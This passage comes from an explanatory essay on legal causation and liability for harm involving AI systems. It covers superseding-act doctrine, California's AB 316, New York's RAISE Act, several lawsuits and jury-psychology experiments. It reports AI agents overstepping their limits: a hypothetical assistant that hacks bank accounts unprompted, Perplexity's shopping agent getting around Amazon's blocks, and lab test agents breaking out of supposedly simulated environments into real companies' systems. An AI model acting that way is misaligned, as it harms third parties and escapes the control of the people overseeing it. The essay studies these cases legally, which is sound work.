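- where it was in use, especially if the setting was high-risk or the users were vulnerable

The first factor reverses the usual defense by treating the gap between Brown's request and the theft as a reason to consider the theft intentional. The proposal works well for businesses. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which Lee and colleagues also discuss, a Canadian tribunal refused to let the airline treat its website chatbot as a separate party solely responsible for what it told customers. The proposal works less well for Brown, because even careful employers are liable for their employees' wrongs, and a similar rule would make an ordinary customer liable for a bank robbery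 after asking a popular product for help with money.

The stranger comparison fits an AI that has no connection with the defendant. Suppose an electric company leaves a control panel without a password, and someone else's AI system finds the panel and uses it to black out the city. If a human saboteur had done this, the company would probably still be liable, because passwords exist to keep saboteurs out. The same reasoning applies when the intruder is an AI, so a court can hold the company liable without deciding what kind of agent an AI is.

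Even with better premises, the conclusion would be too strong, because ruling out one defense doesn't prove that anyone is liable. The makers of the Law Commission's household robot were careful, so a negligence claim against them would fail with or without an intervening act. The phrase "the human behind the system" is also ambiguous, since it could mean the developer, the deployer or the user.

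### The incentive to hand work to an AI

There is also a practical reason not to treat AI systems as intervening agents. *Legal Causation and AI* (2024), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook of private law, warns that doing so would help people avoid liability by using AI.

Suppose a company can use either a clerk or an AI agent to pay its bills. The clerk earns $60,000 a year and makes mistakes that cost outsiders an average of $10,000. The agent costs $40,000 to run, but its mistakes cost outsiders $50,000.

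| | Company pays for mistakes by either | AI's acts are superseding |
|---|---|---|
| Annual cost of the clerk to the company | $70,000 | $70,000 |
| Annual cost of the agent to the company | $90,000 | $40,000 |
| Cheaper choice for the company | Clerk | Agent |

If the agent's acts are superseding, the company saves $30,000 a year by switching, and outsiders bear $50,000 in uncompensated losses. The company would also have a reason to remove any human approval of the agent's payments, because such approval would make it harder to argue that the agent acted alone.

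This argument concerns what the law should be. It supports keeping the company liable for harm it could have reduced by supervising the agent or choosing the clerk more carefully, but it gives much less reason to hold someone liable for an AI act that no sensible precaution would have stopped.

### What California's AB 316 rules out

California has barred the simplest form of the autonomy defense. Under *Civil Code section 1714.46*, passed as AB 316, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law firm Baker Botts describes the ban, which took effect on January 1, 2026, as narrow but targeted.

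If the bank case came before a California court, the ban would cover both the developer and Brown. The table shows how the ban would probably affect five arguments.

| Argument | Effect of AB 316 |
|---|---|
| The system decided by itself to hack accounts, so its developer is not responsible | Barred |
| Proper tests would not have revealed the danger | Allowed, as evidence about causation |
| Nobody could have foreseen that the system would break into a bank | Allowed, as evidence about foreseeability |
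| An outsider had tampered with the system | Allowed, as evidence about causation |
| Brown should have checked the plan | Allowed, as evidence that Brown was also at fault |

A developer barred from arguing that the theft was the system's own decision can still use the same facts to argue that the theft was unforeseeable. The more independent the system was, the more plausible that argument sounds. But to make it, the developer has to discuss what it knew, what it tested and what a careful company would have expected, all of which the barred defense would have let it avoid.

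AB 316 does not itself make people liable if they took enough care. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill begins with the state's existing rule that people are responsible for injuries caused by their lack of ordinary care, and Lee and colleagues stress that the new section does not create strict liability. Zonda would still have to prove that the developer or Brown was careless, or find another basis for its claim.

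### Who "accesses" a computer when an agent does?

In August 2026 a federal appeals court had to decide who an AI agent's act should be attributed to, though not in a negligence case. Perplexity, an AI company, offers a browser with an assistant that can shop for users. Amazon told Perplexity to keep the assistant off its site. Masnick (2026), in *Ninth Circuit*, explains that Perplexity kept letting users send it there and worked around Amazon's attempts to block it. Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, which applies to anyone who intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization. The trial court ordered Perplexity to stop while the case continued.

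The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, set that order aside on August 4. It held that "whoever" means a person and that the assistant, however advanced, is "a tool, not a person", so the word could apply only to Perplexity and its users. ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a website that covers AI lawsuits, quotes the court's description of how the assistant works. The assistant sends images of the page from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. The court did not consider the assistant wholly independent, because it also depends on the user's directions.

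Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) reports that the court concluded the user, not Perplexity, accessed Amazon's computers. Amazon had also sued under a broader California law. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, explains that this claim was also likely to fail because liability under that law, too, depends on who accesses a computer or causes the access.

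The ruling supports the second premise of the argument above, since the court did not treat the assistant as a person whose act could replace the user's. But the court was interpreting one word in a hacking statute and did not decide who should pay for harm. It also decided only whether Amazon was likely to win. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) emphasizes that the court ruled on the facts presented, on a question no appeals court had decided before.

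Amazon's customers had told the assistant to go to Amazon, whereas in the bank case Brown never mentioned a bank. If the court's approach applied anyway, Brown would be the one who accessed Zonda's computers. But the statute requires intentional access, and Brown didn't intend any break-in. The system can't violate the statute because it isn't a person, and the developer may not have accessed anything. So the theft could be a serious intrusion without anyone being guilty of hacking under this law, even if someone is liable in negligence.

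### The 2026 intrusions during AI labs' tests

Masnick describes two sets of real intrusions from July 2026 that raised the same difficulty with no customer involved. First, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found that its models had broken into real companies' systems. In some of those tests, the models were told in their instructions that everything around them was simulated, but because of a configuration error it was not.

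Masnick reports that legal commentators generally think hacking charges are unlikely, because the statute requires intent and no human decided to break in. Masnick adds that the lack of serious damage helps the companies. Prosecutors did convict Robert Morris, whose self-spreading program disrupted much of the early internet in 1988. Masnick distinguishes that case from Amazon's because Morris wrote and released the program, and no user came between Morris and the harm. Like the Morris case, the labs' incidents involved no separate user, since the labs developed, deployed and used the models themselves. But Morris chose to release the program, while the labs meant to keep their models contained.

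The models' acts would be a poor defense for a lab sued for negligence. A test environment for hacking skills has to be secure because the models in it will try to hack. If the lab carelessly left a way out, a break-in elsewhere is exactly the harm that careful containment would have prevented. Hart and Honoré's principle gives the same result for the tests that Anthropic's instructions described as simulations. Even a human tester given those instructions would not have made an informed choice, so the tester's break-in would not have ended the causal link between the harm and whoever set up the test.

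### When a person acts last: *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

The intervening-act principle is a greater obstacle for victims when a chatbot acts first and a person then does the harm, because that person can be a free and responsible agent.

Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he died by suicide in 2024, after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI, an app for talking with fictional characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google in October 2024. In *Testimony of Megan Garcia* (2025), she told a US Senate subcommittee that the chatbots had posed as a romantic partner and a licensed therapist. When Sewell confided suicidal thoughts, the app neither alerted an adult nor directed him to a person who could help.

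American courts traditionally treated suicide as a superseding act, because they saw it as the person's own deliberate choice. They made exceptions, such as when the defendant had a duty to prevent it or had caused the mental state that led to it. On Garcia's account of the facts, this death would be a strong candidate for an exception. It is also hard to call the act of a distressed 14-year-old free and informed, as Hart and Honoré's conditions require, if the app had deepened his attachment to a fictional character over months.

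The companies also argued that the chatbot's messages were protected speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida dismissed some of Garcia's claims and let others proceed. According to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, the judge found that the companies had "created a foreseeable risk of harm" by releasing the app and were in a position to control that risk.

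The court ruled on Garcia's allegations before anyone had proved them, and Lee and colleagues note that it did not resolve the merits. It let the case continue despite the boy's own final act, without deciding whether that act was superseding. A trial might have decided that, but the parties agreed to settle in January 2026. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (JURIST, 2026) reports that they had 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case, and *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) described Character.AI as having settled by June.

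### The Florida State University shooting suits

It is harder to hold an earlier party responsible when the last person to act is an adult who intends to kill. In April 2025 a gunman killed two people at Florida State University and wounded several others. Phoenix Ikner, a student there, has pleaded not guilty to murder. Vandana Joshi, whose husband, Tiru Chabba, was killed, sued OpenAI and Ikner in federal court in May 2026.

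News4JAX's *Family sues OpenAI, says ChatGPT helped Florida State shooter plan attack* (2026) reports that Joshi accuses OpenAI of negligence and selling a defective product, and Ikner of battery. According to the complaint, ChatGPT reinforced Ikner's beliefs and did not flag the conversations for human review. PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting* adds that Joshi thinks OpenAI should have built in a way to alert someone that police might need to investigate.

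OpenAI denies responsibility for the shooting. A spokesperson told the Associated Press that ChatGPT had given factual answers available from many public sources and had not encouraged illegal activity (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI also asked the court to dismiss a suit over the shooting, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

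If the gunman acted freely and knew what he was doing, Hart and Honoré's principle favors OpenAI. On that view, ChatGPT supplied information much as a shop supplies a knife, and responsibility stops with the gunman. Joshi's best answer is the exception for the sleeping guard. If a careful company would have flagged conversations that revealed a plan to kill, then a killing is the very harm that flagging should have prevented, and the gunman's free choice can't be a superseding cause. The dispute then depends on whether OpenAI had such a duty and what it could have foreseen, both of which OpenAI contests in its motion.

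The two sides also describe the foreseeable event differently. Joshi said that OpenAI "knew this would happen", because it had happened before. Joshi is referring to violence by some user, while OpenAI's argument is about this gunman's particular plan. The broad description fits a claim that the whole product lacked a safeguard. A claim that OpenAI should have warned someone about this gunman needs evidence that his own conversations revealed enough to act on.

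OpenAI's point about public information raises a but-for question. If the gunman could easily have found the same answers elsewhere, removing only ChatGPT's answers might not have prevented the shooting. The argument is weaker against the claim about flagging, because a web search would not have replaced a missing report to the police. The Snapchat case helps Joshi more with the claim that ChatGPT reinforced the gunman's beliefs than with the claim that it answered his questions, because the alleged defect in that case gave McGee a motive to speed. The cases also differ because McGee was reckless but, unlike the gunman, was not trying to hurt anyone.

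The motion appears to be pending. Joshi responded to OpenAI's defense by arguing that free speech protections can't shield the company's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. A survivor filed another federal suit in August, as Sutton (2026) reported in *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*. By June, plaintiffs had filed more than 20 suits against OpenAI over harm allegedly linked to ChatGPT, according to WNYC's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses*. They included families of victims of a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. Florida has also sued the company and is conducting a separate criminal investigation.

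### The clause New York removed

New York briefly adopted a written test for human intervening acts. The version of its Responsible AI Safety and Education Act enacted in December 2025 covered "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or through certain crimes committed by an AI without meaningful human intervention. AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) reproduces the text. If a human actor intervened and inflicted the harm, it counted as resulting from the developer's activities only if all of these conditions held:

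- The developer's activities were a substantial factor in the harm.
- The human's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence of those activities.
- The developer could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm through a different design, security measures or safety protocols.

Under this clause, a free human act would not always have ended the developer's responsibility, but the "probable consequence" condition could have been hard to meet. Suppose a model has 100 million users, and each has a one in 100 million chance of using it to build a weapon. Any particular user is extremely unlikely to do so, but if the users act independently, the chance that at least one of them will is 63%. Whether the condition was met could therefore depend on whether a court considered the chance that the particular person who built the weapon would do so, or the chance that any user would.

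The New York State Legislature's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), which takes effect on January 1, 2027, omits that clause and has no other rule on intervening human actors. It replaces "critical harm" with "catastrophic risk", which includes a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will "materially contribute" to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. A model can materially contribute to a harm that a person deliberately inflicts, for instance by giving expert help with a biological weapon. The definition excludes risks from information that is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form, an exclusion that resembles OpenAI's argument about ChatGPT's answers.

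Under New York's RAISE Act, large developers may still argue that "another person, entity, or factor" was responsible for a harm. Unlike AB 316, the act does not prevent them from naming the AI's own autonomy as that factor. This difference will seldom matter, because victims can't sue under the act and its main penalties are for violations such as failing to publish required documents, report incidents or follow the developer's own safety framework. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the amendment cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. A victim in New York who wants compensation will have to use other legal remedies, which the act leaves intact, and rely on the ordinary rules about superseding acts.

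## How people judge who caused the harm

The jurors who usually decide proximate cause bring their own ideas about causes to court. People rank the causes they identify, which the but-for and NESS tests do not do. *Plural Causes* (Konuk, Quillien and Mascarenhas, 2026) gives the example of a forest that catches fire after a lightning strike. Most people call the lightning the cause and leave out the oxygen in the air, although they know the fire needed both. Psychologists call this causal selection. People already know how an event came about, and they pick out one or two of its causes as the important ones.

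People who explain an event have to leave out most of its causes. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of research on how people explain things, mentions a story about a fatal car accident that contains more than 20 events and 30 causes in only a few paragraphs. People tend to pick causes close to the outcome, acts that broke a rule, and acts whose result the person intended or foresaw. *MoCa* (2023), which compares the judgments of people and language models, adds that people are more likely to pick actions than failures to act, and malfunctioning machines than working ones.

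In the bank case, most of these influences make people more likely to judge that the AI system caused the harm, because it acted last and chose to steal, while Brown only made an ordinary request.

### Rare causes in the bank and grid cases

People also consider how unusual each cause was, but whether they favor an unusual cause depends on how the causes combine. Konuk and colleagues explain that people favor the least expected cause when every cause was necessary, and the most expected when each was sufficient on its own. *Quantitative causal selection patterns in token causation* notes that researchers have studied the second pattern less.

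One model that Konuk and colleagues describe accounts for both patterns. In this model, people imagine many alternative versions of an event, in which common things happen often and rare things seldom. They rate each cause by how strongly it correlates with the outcome across those versions. A correlation of 0 means no connection, and 1 means a perfect one. The table applies a simplified form of the model to the bank and grid cases, using invented probabilities. In the full model, the imagined versions also stay close to what really happened.

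| Cause | How often it happens in the imagined versions | Correlation with the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Bank case: Brown asks for money | 90% | 0.10 |
| Bank case: the system chooses to hack | 10% | 0.94 |
| Grid case: a person orders an attack | 20% | 0.95 |
| Grid case: an AI attacks unprompted | 2% | 0.27 |

The AI's misbehavior is the rarer cause in both cases, but it stands out only in the bank case. The model also implies that if agents broke rules more often, the system's choice in the bank case would stand out less, and people would give Brown's request relatively more weight. The change might be small, because people also treat wrong acts as abnormal, and theft is wrong however common it is.

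People don't always select a single cause. In two experiments, Konuk and colleagues found that people judge a pair of causes as a unit and don't simply combine their ratings of each one. In the bank case, the model gives the maximum score of 1 to "Brown's request and the system's choice". Researchers who ask about only one party at a time can't tell whether people would prefer that answer.

### Five experiments on the bank case

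Carro and Lagnado recruited adults in the UK and the US through an online platform and showed them versions of the bank case. Participants scored causality, blame, how foreseeable the theft was to each party, and how likely the theft would have been without that party. The table gives the average causality scores.

| Study and version | Person | AI | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Brown asks for money | 42.2 | 80.4 | |
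| 2. Brown orders the hacking | 82.0 | 62.2 | |
| 2. Brown asks for money | 50.9 | 79.5 | |
| 2. The AI sets its own goal | 48.0 | 78.1 | |
| 3. The AI orders Brown to hack | 84.4 | 56.3 | |
| 3. The AI asks Brown for money | 92.7 | 27.4 | |
| 4. Brown orders the hacking; developer ignored its test results | 85.7 | 54.3 | 77.9 |
| 4. Brown asks for money; developer skipped tests | 38.1 | 73.3 | 81.8 |
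| 5. Brown orders the hacking; AI in two parts | 88.7 | Language model 51.8, tool 56.7 | |
| 5. Brown asks for money; AI in two parts | 25.0 | Language model 68.7, tool 78.4 | |

The first study gave fifty people the basic version of the case. They scored the AI far above Brown for causality, and the gap was nearly as large for blame (78.4 for the AI, 45.0 for Brown). When they explained their scores, they most often mentioned what each party intended or could foresee (26% of explanations), followed by autonomy (20%) and broken norms (18%).

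Participants read in the story that Brown's request had triggered the theft. Yet on average they put the likelihood of the theft without Brown at 38 out of 100, perhaps because some assumed that another user would have made a similar request. If so, their baseline differed from the one a court would use.

### Who chose the means

The second study had 162 participants and varied how much the AI decided. When Brown ordered the hacking, participants gave Brown a causality score of 82 and the AI 62. When Brown asked only for money, the AI scored higher than Brown. In a third version, Brown only told the AI about plans for a political campaign, and the AI hacked the accounts without being asked because it concluded that money would increase its own influence. The scores barely changed from the second version. Choosing the means was therefore enough for participants to see the AI as the greater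 cause, and choosing the goal as well had no measurable further effect.

In the version where Brown gave the order, participants scored Brown 20 points higher than the AI for causality. The but-for test can't explain this gap, because they thought the theft about equally unlikely without Brown (24 out of 100) and without the AI (22).

That result is unusual, because people tend to give the higher score to whoever carries out the harm. In *Attribution of Responsibility Between Agents in a Causal Chain of Events*, Cheung, Qiao and Lagnado (2024) told 90 people in the UK about a man who instructed a hired attacker to assault a woman, who died of her injuries. Participants rated the attacker 89.9 for causal responsibility and the man who gave the instructions 75.0. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see a hired attacker as free to refuse, but see an AI that follows orders as under its user's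 control.

The third study swapped the roles, with 160 new participants. When the AI ordered Brown to hack the bank and Brown did it, Brown scored 84 and the AI 56. Participants therefore saw Brown as the main cause whether Brown gave the order or obeyed it. When the AI asked only for money and Brown decided to steal, Brown scored 93 and the AI 27. Before the swap, when Brown asked only for money and the AI decided to steal, the AI had scored 80.

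In each role, a human scored higher than an AI that did the same thing. The comparison is imperfect because Carro and Lagnado ran the two studies separately, and participants in the third study were about seven years older on average. But the differences were large, between 13 and 26 points.

### Adding a developer

The fourth study's scenario also included the company that developed the system. In one version, the developer's tests had shown that the system could identify banking systems and suggest ways to attack them, but the developer released it anyway to beat its competitors. In the other, the developer had skipped its security tests, and Brown went grocery shopping while the system worked.

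The developer scored about 80 in both versions, although it was far from the theft and, in the second, had only failed to act. Its broken duty apparently outweighed people's usual preference for nearby causes over distant ones and for actions over omissions.

In the version where Brown asked only for money, Brown's score was 38, down from 51 in the second study. The AI's fell from 80 to 73, a change too small to distinguish from chance. Carro and Lagnado conclude that adding a human to the story affects how people judge other humans but not how they judge the AI. Their own analysis supports this only weakly, because the fall in Brown's score was just large enough to be statistically significant, and they found no reliable evidence that it was larger than the fall in the AI's. A careless developer may make an innocent user seem less of a cause, but when Brown had ordered the hacking, the developer's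 presence didn't lower Brown's score at all.

### Splitting the AI in two

In the fifth study, Carro and Lagnado described the same system as two components: a language model that interpreted the request and planned the theft, and an agentic tool that carried it out. When Brown asked only for money, the tool scored 78, the model 69 and Brown 25. Brown's score was half what it was when the story presented the AI as one system, although Brown did the same thing in both versions.

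Carro and Lagnado report that the split also lowered the AI's causality score from 79.5 to 68.7, but 68.7 is the score for the language model alone. The two components averaged 73.5. The effect on Brown is clearer, so a lawyer defending a user might help the client by describing the AI as a collection of separate parts.

Participants thought that several parties could each be a major cause. When Brown ordered the hacking and the developer had ignored its test results, the three causality scores added up to 218. Participants' scores for Brown sometimes fell when the story mentioned more parties, but they weren't dividing a fixed amount of causality.

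### Cars, robots and radiologists

Awad, Levine and Bonnefon (2020) seem to have found the opposite of Carro and Lagnado's first result. Their participants read about a car that killed a pedestrian while a human and a machine shared control, one driving and the other ready to step in. When only one of them made a mistake, participants mainly blamed that one, whether human or machine. When both made mistakes, participants rated the human higher for blame and causal responsibility. The gap was about 17 points in the first two studies (786 and 382 participants), but only 2.6 points in the largest (2,000 participants).

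This finding conflicts with the bank case less than it seems to, because Brown and the AI did not do equally wrong things there. It is closer to the role swap, where people also judged a human more harshly than an AI for the same act. People also seemed to judge a machine less harshly when it shared control with a human. In the first study, a machine driver scored 68 when its backup was another machine, but 57 when the backup was a human who made the same mistake.

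*Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) reports that people blamed automated vehicles more than human drivers, however difficult the situation was. This is harder to reconcile with the role swap. One possible reason for the difference is that the vehicle study involved driving mistakes, while the person in the role swap deliberately committed a crime. Findings on robots are also mixed. Carro and Lagnado cite a 2021 study by Michael Stuart and Markus Kneer in which people blamed a robot less than a human or a company for the same farming decision. They also cite a 2015 study by Bertram Malle and colleagues in which people blamed robots more than humans for refusing to sacrifice one person for the good of many.

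An AI can change how people judge a doctor even if it did nothing to cause the harm. Medicine@Brown (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people acted as jurors in invented lawsuits against radiologists who had missed either bleeding in a stroke patient's brain or an abnormality in a patient's chest. According to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*, participants were more likely to hold the radiologist culpable if an AI had detected the problem. The radiologist's mistake had the same effect on the patient either way, but the AI's correct answer made the mistake look easier to avoid.

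Telling participants how often the AI was wrong weakened this effect. Penn State also reports that participants judged radiologists more favorably when they had agreed with the AI. AJMC (2026) describes a follow-up experiment in which participants sided with the patient less often when the radiologist had used the AI in a double reading of the scan than in a single reading.

Judgments of responsibility also depend on who is asked. *From Assistance to Autonomy*, the plan for a Romanian study of AI in facial surgery, summarizes surveys in which the public mostly held doctors responsible for harm in AI-assisted care, while doctors more often pointed to developers and institutions. In *Responsible Clinical AI in Dentistry*, a Romanian survey, 77.4% of respondents held the clinician responsible for a wrong AI-assisted diagnosis, 49.5% the developer and 28.3% the institution. Many respondents named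 more than one party, so the figures add up to more than 100%.

### What jurors do with the AI's share

A court can't hold an AI system liable, so jurors who blame one have to shift that blame to someone else. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied who receives it in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* They taught 199 Americans simplified legal tests for fault, including the but-for test, and gave each two cases. In one case, an AI agent deleted a business's files after the person in charge of the server had ignored two emails recommending backups. Participants divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the user and the AI itself.

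About 36% of participants gave the AI some fault in at least one case. The researchers then explained that an AI is not a legal person and can't bear fault, and asked everyone to divide the fault again. The table compares one participant's response with two simple ways of reassigning the AI's 15%.

| | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant's first answer | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
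| If the company took the AI's share | 10% | 55% | 35% | |
| If the others grew in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% | |
| Participant's second answer | 25% | 30% | 45% | |

This participant lowered the company's share and more than doubled the victim's, which would reduce what the victim could recover. Of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI, 71 (73%) moved at least part of its share to the victim or the user. That figure overstates the problem because the shares had to total 100%, so the victim's and user's shares would have risen even if participants had simply scaled up everyone else's share in proportion. In 27% of answers, the victim or user received more fault than proportional scaling would have given them.

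Participants gave the AI no fault in three quarters of the first answers. Carro and Lagnado's participants, however, gave the AI an average blame score of 78 in the basic bank case. Several differences between the experiments could explain this, including the cases, the training in legal tests and the fixed total. Seeing AI systems as having minds probably isn't the main reason people blame them. Carro and Lagnado cite a 2024 study by Minjoo Joo in which people who perceived a mind in an AI blamed it more, but Nguyen and colleagues found at most a weak link.

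### Should juries follow these intuitions?

Hart and Honoré thought that the law's idea of causation rests on common sense, which tends to single out free and deliberate human acts. Carro and Lagnado's results suggest that common sense now partly extends this treatment to machines. A jury that followed common sense in the bank case might treat the AI's choice as the main cause, but it would not necessarily dismiss the humans' role. Participants still gave Brown a causality score of 42 in the first study, and gave the careless developer a higher score than the AI in the fourth.

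The psychologist Mark Alicke argued that people judge a harmful act by how much control they think the person had over it, and that the wish to blame someone can inflate that judgment. In *The good, the bad, and the timely*, Kevin Reuter and colleagues report that when someone neither intended nor foresaw an effect, people were less willing to call that person its cause if the effect was bad. Alicke's account doesn't fully explain this result, because people would have been more willing if the wish to blame always drove their judgments.

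Another defense of causal selection is that it is useful. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) treats naming a cause as a way to tell a listener what to change in similar situations. On this view, people who call the AI's choice the cause of the theft aren't making a mistake, since an AI that refuses to steal would prevent more thefts than users who stop asking for money. But a jury has to decide who should pay for the harm, and changing that person's behavior may not be the best way to prevent similar harms.

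The stronger evidence of bias is in cases where people expect too much of humans. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, Niek Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) found that people blame drivers for crashes the drivers could not reasonably have avoided. They point out that it is unreasonable to expect a driver to stay alert while the car drives itself and then take over immediately when it fails. Awad and colleagues worry that if juries blame the human whenever both the human and the machine make mistakes, manufacturers will face too little pressure to fix their machines, so safety standards for shared control may have to come from legislation.

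How far these results apply to real trials is uncertain. Most of the experiments used short written stories, and Carro and Lagnado presented participants with settled facts. Jurors, by contrast, hear disputed evidence and discuss it with one another. Many participants were British or American, and what people say in an online study may differ from what they would do in court.

Some reassuring evidence suggests that jurors rarely adjust their judgments of fault to change the compensation. Nguyen and colleagues told some participants about legal rules under which a small change in fault has a large effect on compensation, such as a rule that victims who are at least 50% at fault recover nothing. Only 10 of 258 answers crossed such a threshold after participants learned the rule, compared with 3 of 131 from participants who had not been told about one. One participant who had learned the rule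 cut a victim's share from 50% to 49%, calling it "a small adjustment".

Courts could also reduce the known distortions without asking jurors to give up common sense. They could ask about factual causation separately from fault, since people readily call a party an important cause without applying the but-for test. The AI's error rate is useful evidence in cases like the radiologists'. Judges could also tell jurors who is responsible for the AI's conduct. Nguyen and colleagues told participants only that the AI could not bear fault, so participants had to decide for themselves where to assign its share.

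## Dividing responsibility for one harm

When several parties caused one harm, someone has to decide how much each of them should pay. The but-for and NESS tests can't settle this, because under both of them an act either is a cause or isn't. Dividing the payment by causation would require showing that one act was more of a cause than another, and philosophers and lawyers disagree about whether causation comes in degrees.

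### The 1/(N + 1) measure

In 2004 Halpern and Hana Chockler, another computer scientist, proposed a way to measure degrees of responsibility. Halpern explains it with an election. If Mr. B beats Mr. G by 6 votes to 5, any one of the six winning voters could have changed the result. If the vote is 11–0, five others would have to switch sides before any single vote mattered, so each voter seems less responsible for the victory. The measure is:

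degree of responsibility = 1 / (N + 1)

N is the smallest number of changes to the facts that would make the outcome depend on the act. In the 6–5 election N is 0, and each winning voter scores 1. In the 11–0 election N is 5, and each voter scores 1/6. Anything that was not a cause scores 0.

In the bank case, the theft already depends on both Brown's request and the system's choice to hack, so each scores 1. In the grid case, the blackout would depend on the attacker if the second AI had not attacked. That is one change, so the attacker and the second AI each score 1/2. The table also includes the late version of the grid case and the hospital case, in which seven simultaneous mistakes destroyed the records when five would have been enough.

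| Case | N | Score of each party | Sum of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank case | 0 | Brown 1, AI system 1 | 2 |
| Grid case, attacks land together | 1 | Attacker 1/2, second AI 1/2 | 1 |
| Grid case, second attack five minutes late | 0 for the attacker | Attacker 1, second AI 0 | 1 |
| Seven servers wiped, five enough | 2 | 1/3 for each mistake | 2 1/3 |

The attacker scores 1 in the late version because the second AI's commands didn't shut anything down, and holding that fact fixed doesn't count as a change. In the hospital case, undoing two of the other mistakes would make the loss depend on the mistake being assessed.

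The scores don't have to add up to 1, because they are not shares of a total. The Shapley value, a formula from game theory, does divide a total among contributors. To get shares, a court would have to rescale the scores, which would give Brown and the system half each in one case, and the attacker and the second AI half each in the other. Rescaling would erase the difference between the two cases that the measure was meant to capture.

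### What each party knew

The 1/(N + 1) measure depends on all the facts, including facts nobody knew at the time. Chockler and Halpern therefore define blame separately, as the degree of responsibility a party should have expected given what it knew. Halpern's example is a firing squad of ten marksmen. One rifle has live bullets, the others have blanks, and nobody knows which is which. Only the marksman with the live bullets caused the death and has a degree of responsibility of 1. But each of the ten had a one in ten chance of being that person, so each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

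Suppose the attacker in the grid case thought there was a 20% chance that another AI would strike at the same moment. The attacker's degree of blame is then:

0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 1/2 = 0.9

If Brown thought the request had a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to a theft, Brown's degree of blame is 0.001. A developer whose own tests had shown the system stealing in 12% of such tasks would have a degree of blame of 0.12. Halpern notes that, for legal purposes, what someone should have known may matter more than what they believed. A developer can't escape blame by skipping the tests, just as a doctor who prescribes a fatal drug can't escape it by never having read about the side effects.

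This definition leaves out how bad the harm was and how easily the party could have prevented it. Negligence law takes both into account, so a degree of blame is at most one part of legal fault. For example, it may be careless to run even a one in 1,000 risk if one extra sentence in the request would have removed it.

*Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (Beckers, 2023) defines responsibility in a way that can apply to AI systems as well as people. An agent is responsible for an outcome if it had control over its action, the action caused the outcome, and the agent believed it could have avoided responsibility by doing something else. Control is a demanding idea in philosophy, but Beckers simplifies it for machines by treating an AI system as in control of any action that results from its program running correctly. Beckers uses the counterfactual NESS definition of causation.

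The condition about belief requires two comparisons. An agent should choose the action that makes the harm least likely. If several actions tie, it should choose the one that makes the agent itself least likely to cause the harm. Suppose the grid attacker knows that the second AI is about to attack and will succeed. Holding back would not make a blackout less likely, so the attacker could plead that the city was going to lose power anyway. But the attacker is still responsible, because holding back would have kept the attacker from being a cause of the blackout. Beckers reaches the same verdict about two snipers whose bullets pierce a victim's heart at exactly the same moment.

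In the bank case, the system meets all three conditions if it expected a lawful plan to carry less risk of theft. Brown fails the belief condition if it never occurred to Brown that the system might steal. The only responsible party would then be the system, which can't pay. This doesn't make the definition wrong, since Beckers sets aside blame and the wider question of accountability. But a correct account of moral responsibility could leave Zonda with no one to sue.

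### Kaiserman and Wright on shares

The philosopher Alex Kaiserman argues that causes contribute to different degrees, just as some co-authors write more of a book than others. Kaiserman has used this idea to defend partial liability, under which a defendant pays only to the degree that the wrongful act contributed to the loss.

In Kaiserman's view, Chockler and Halpern's measure gets the main cases the wrong way round. When two assassins each fire a fatal shot at the same moment, each shot fully caused the death, so each assassin is as responsible as one acting alone. If it took both bullets to kill an unusually tough victim, each shot only partly caused the death, so each assassin is less responsible. By the same reasoning, the attacker in the grid case is fully responsible for the blackout, but Brown is only partly responsible for the theft.

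Kaiserman accuses Chockler and Halpern of the "pie fallacy", the mistake of treating responsibility as a fixed total, so that each party's share shrinks as more parties join in. The philosopher Michael Zimmerman warned against this in 1985. When the second AI joins the attack on the grid, it doesn't change what the attacker did, knew or intended, so it is hard to see why the attacker's responsibility should fall by half. Participants in the bank case experiments seem to have avoided the fallacy, since their causality scores for the parties added up to far more than 100.

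Kaiserman calls Brown partly responsible without making the same mistake. In Kaiserman's view, Brown's responsibility is partial because the request was only part of the cause of the theft, not because another party bears the rest of the responsibility. If a random fault had turned the request into a theft, Brown's degree of responsibility would be the same. This helps in AI cases because we can assess the human's responsibility without first deciding whether an AI system can be responsible for anything.

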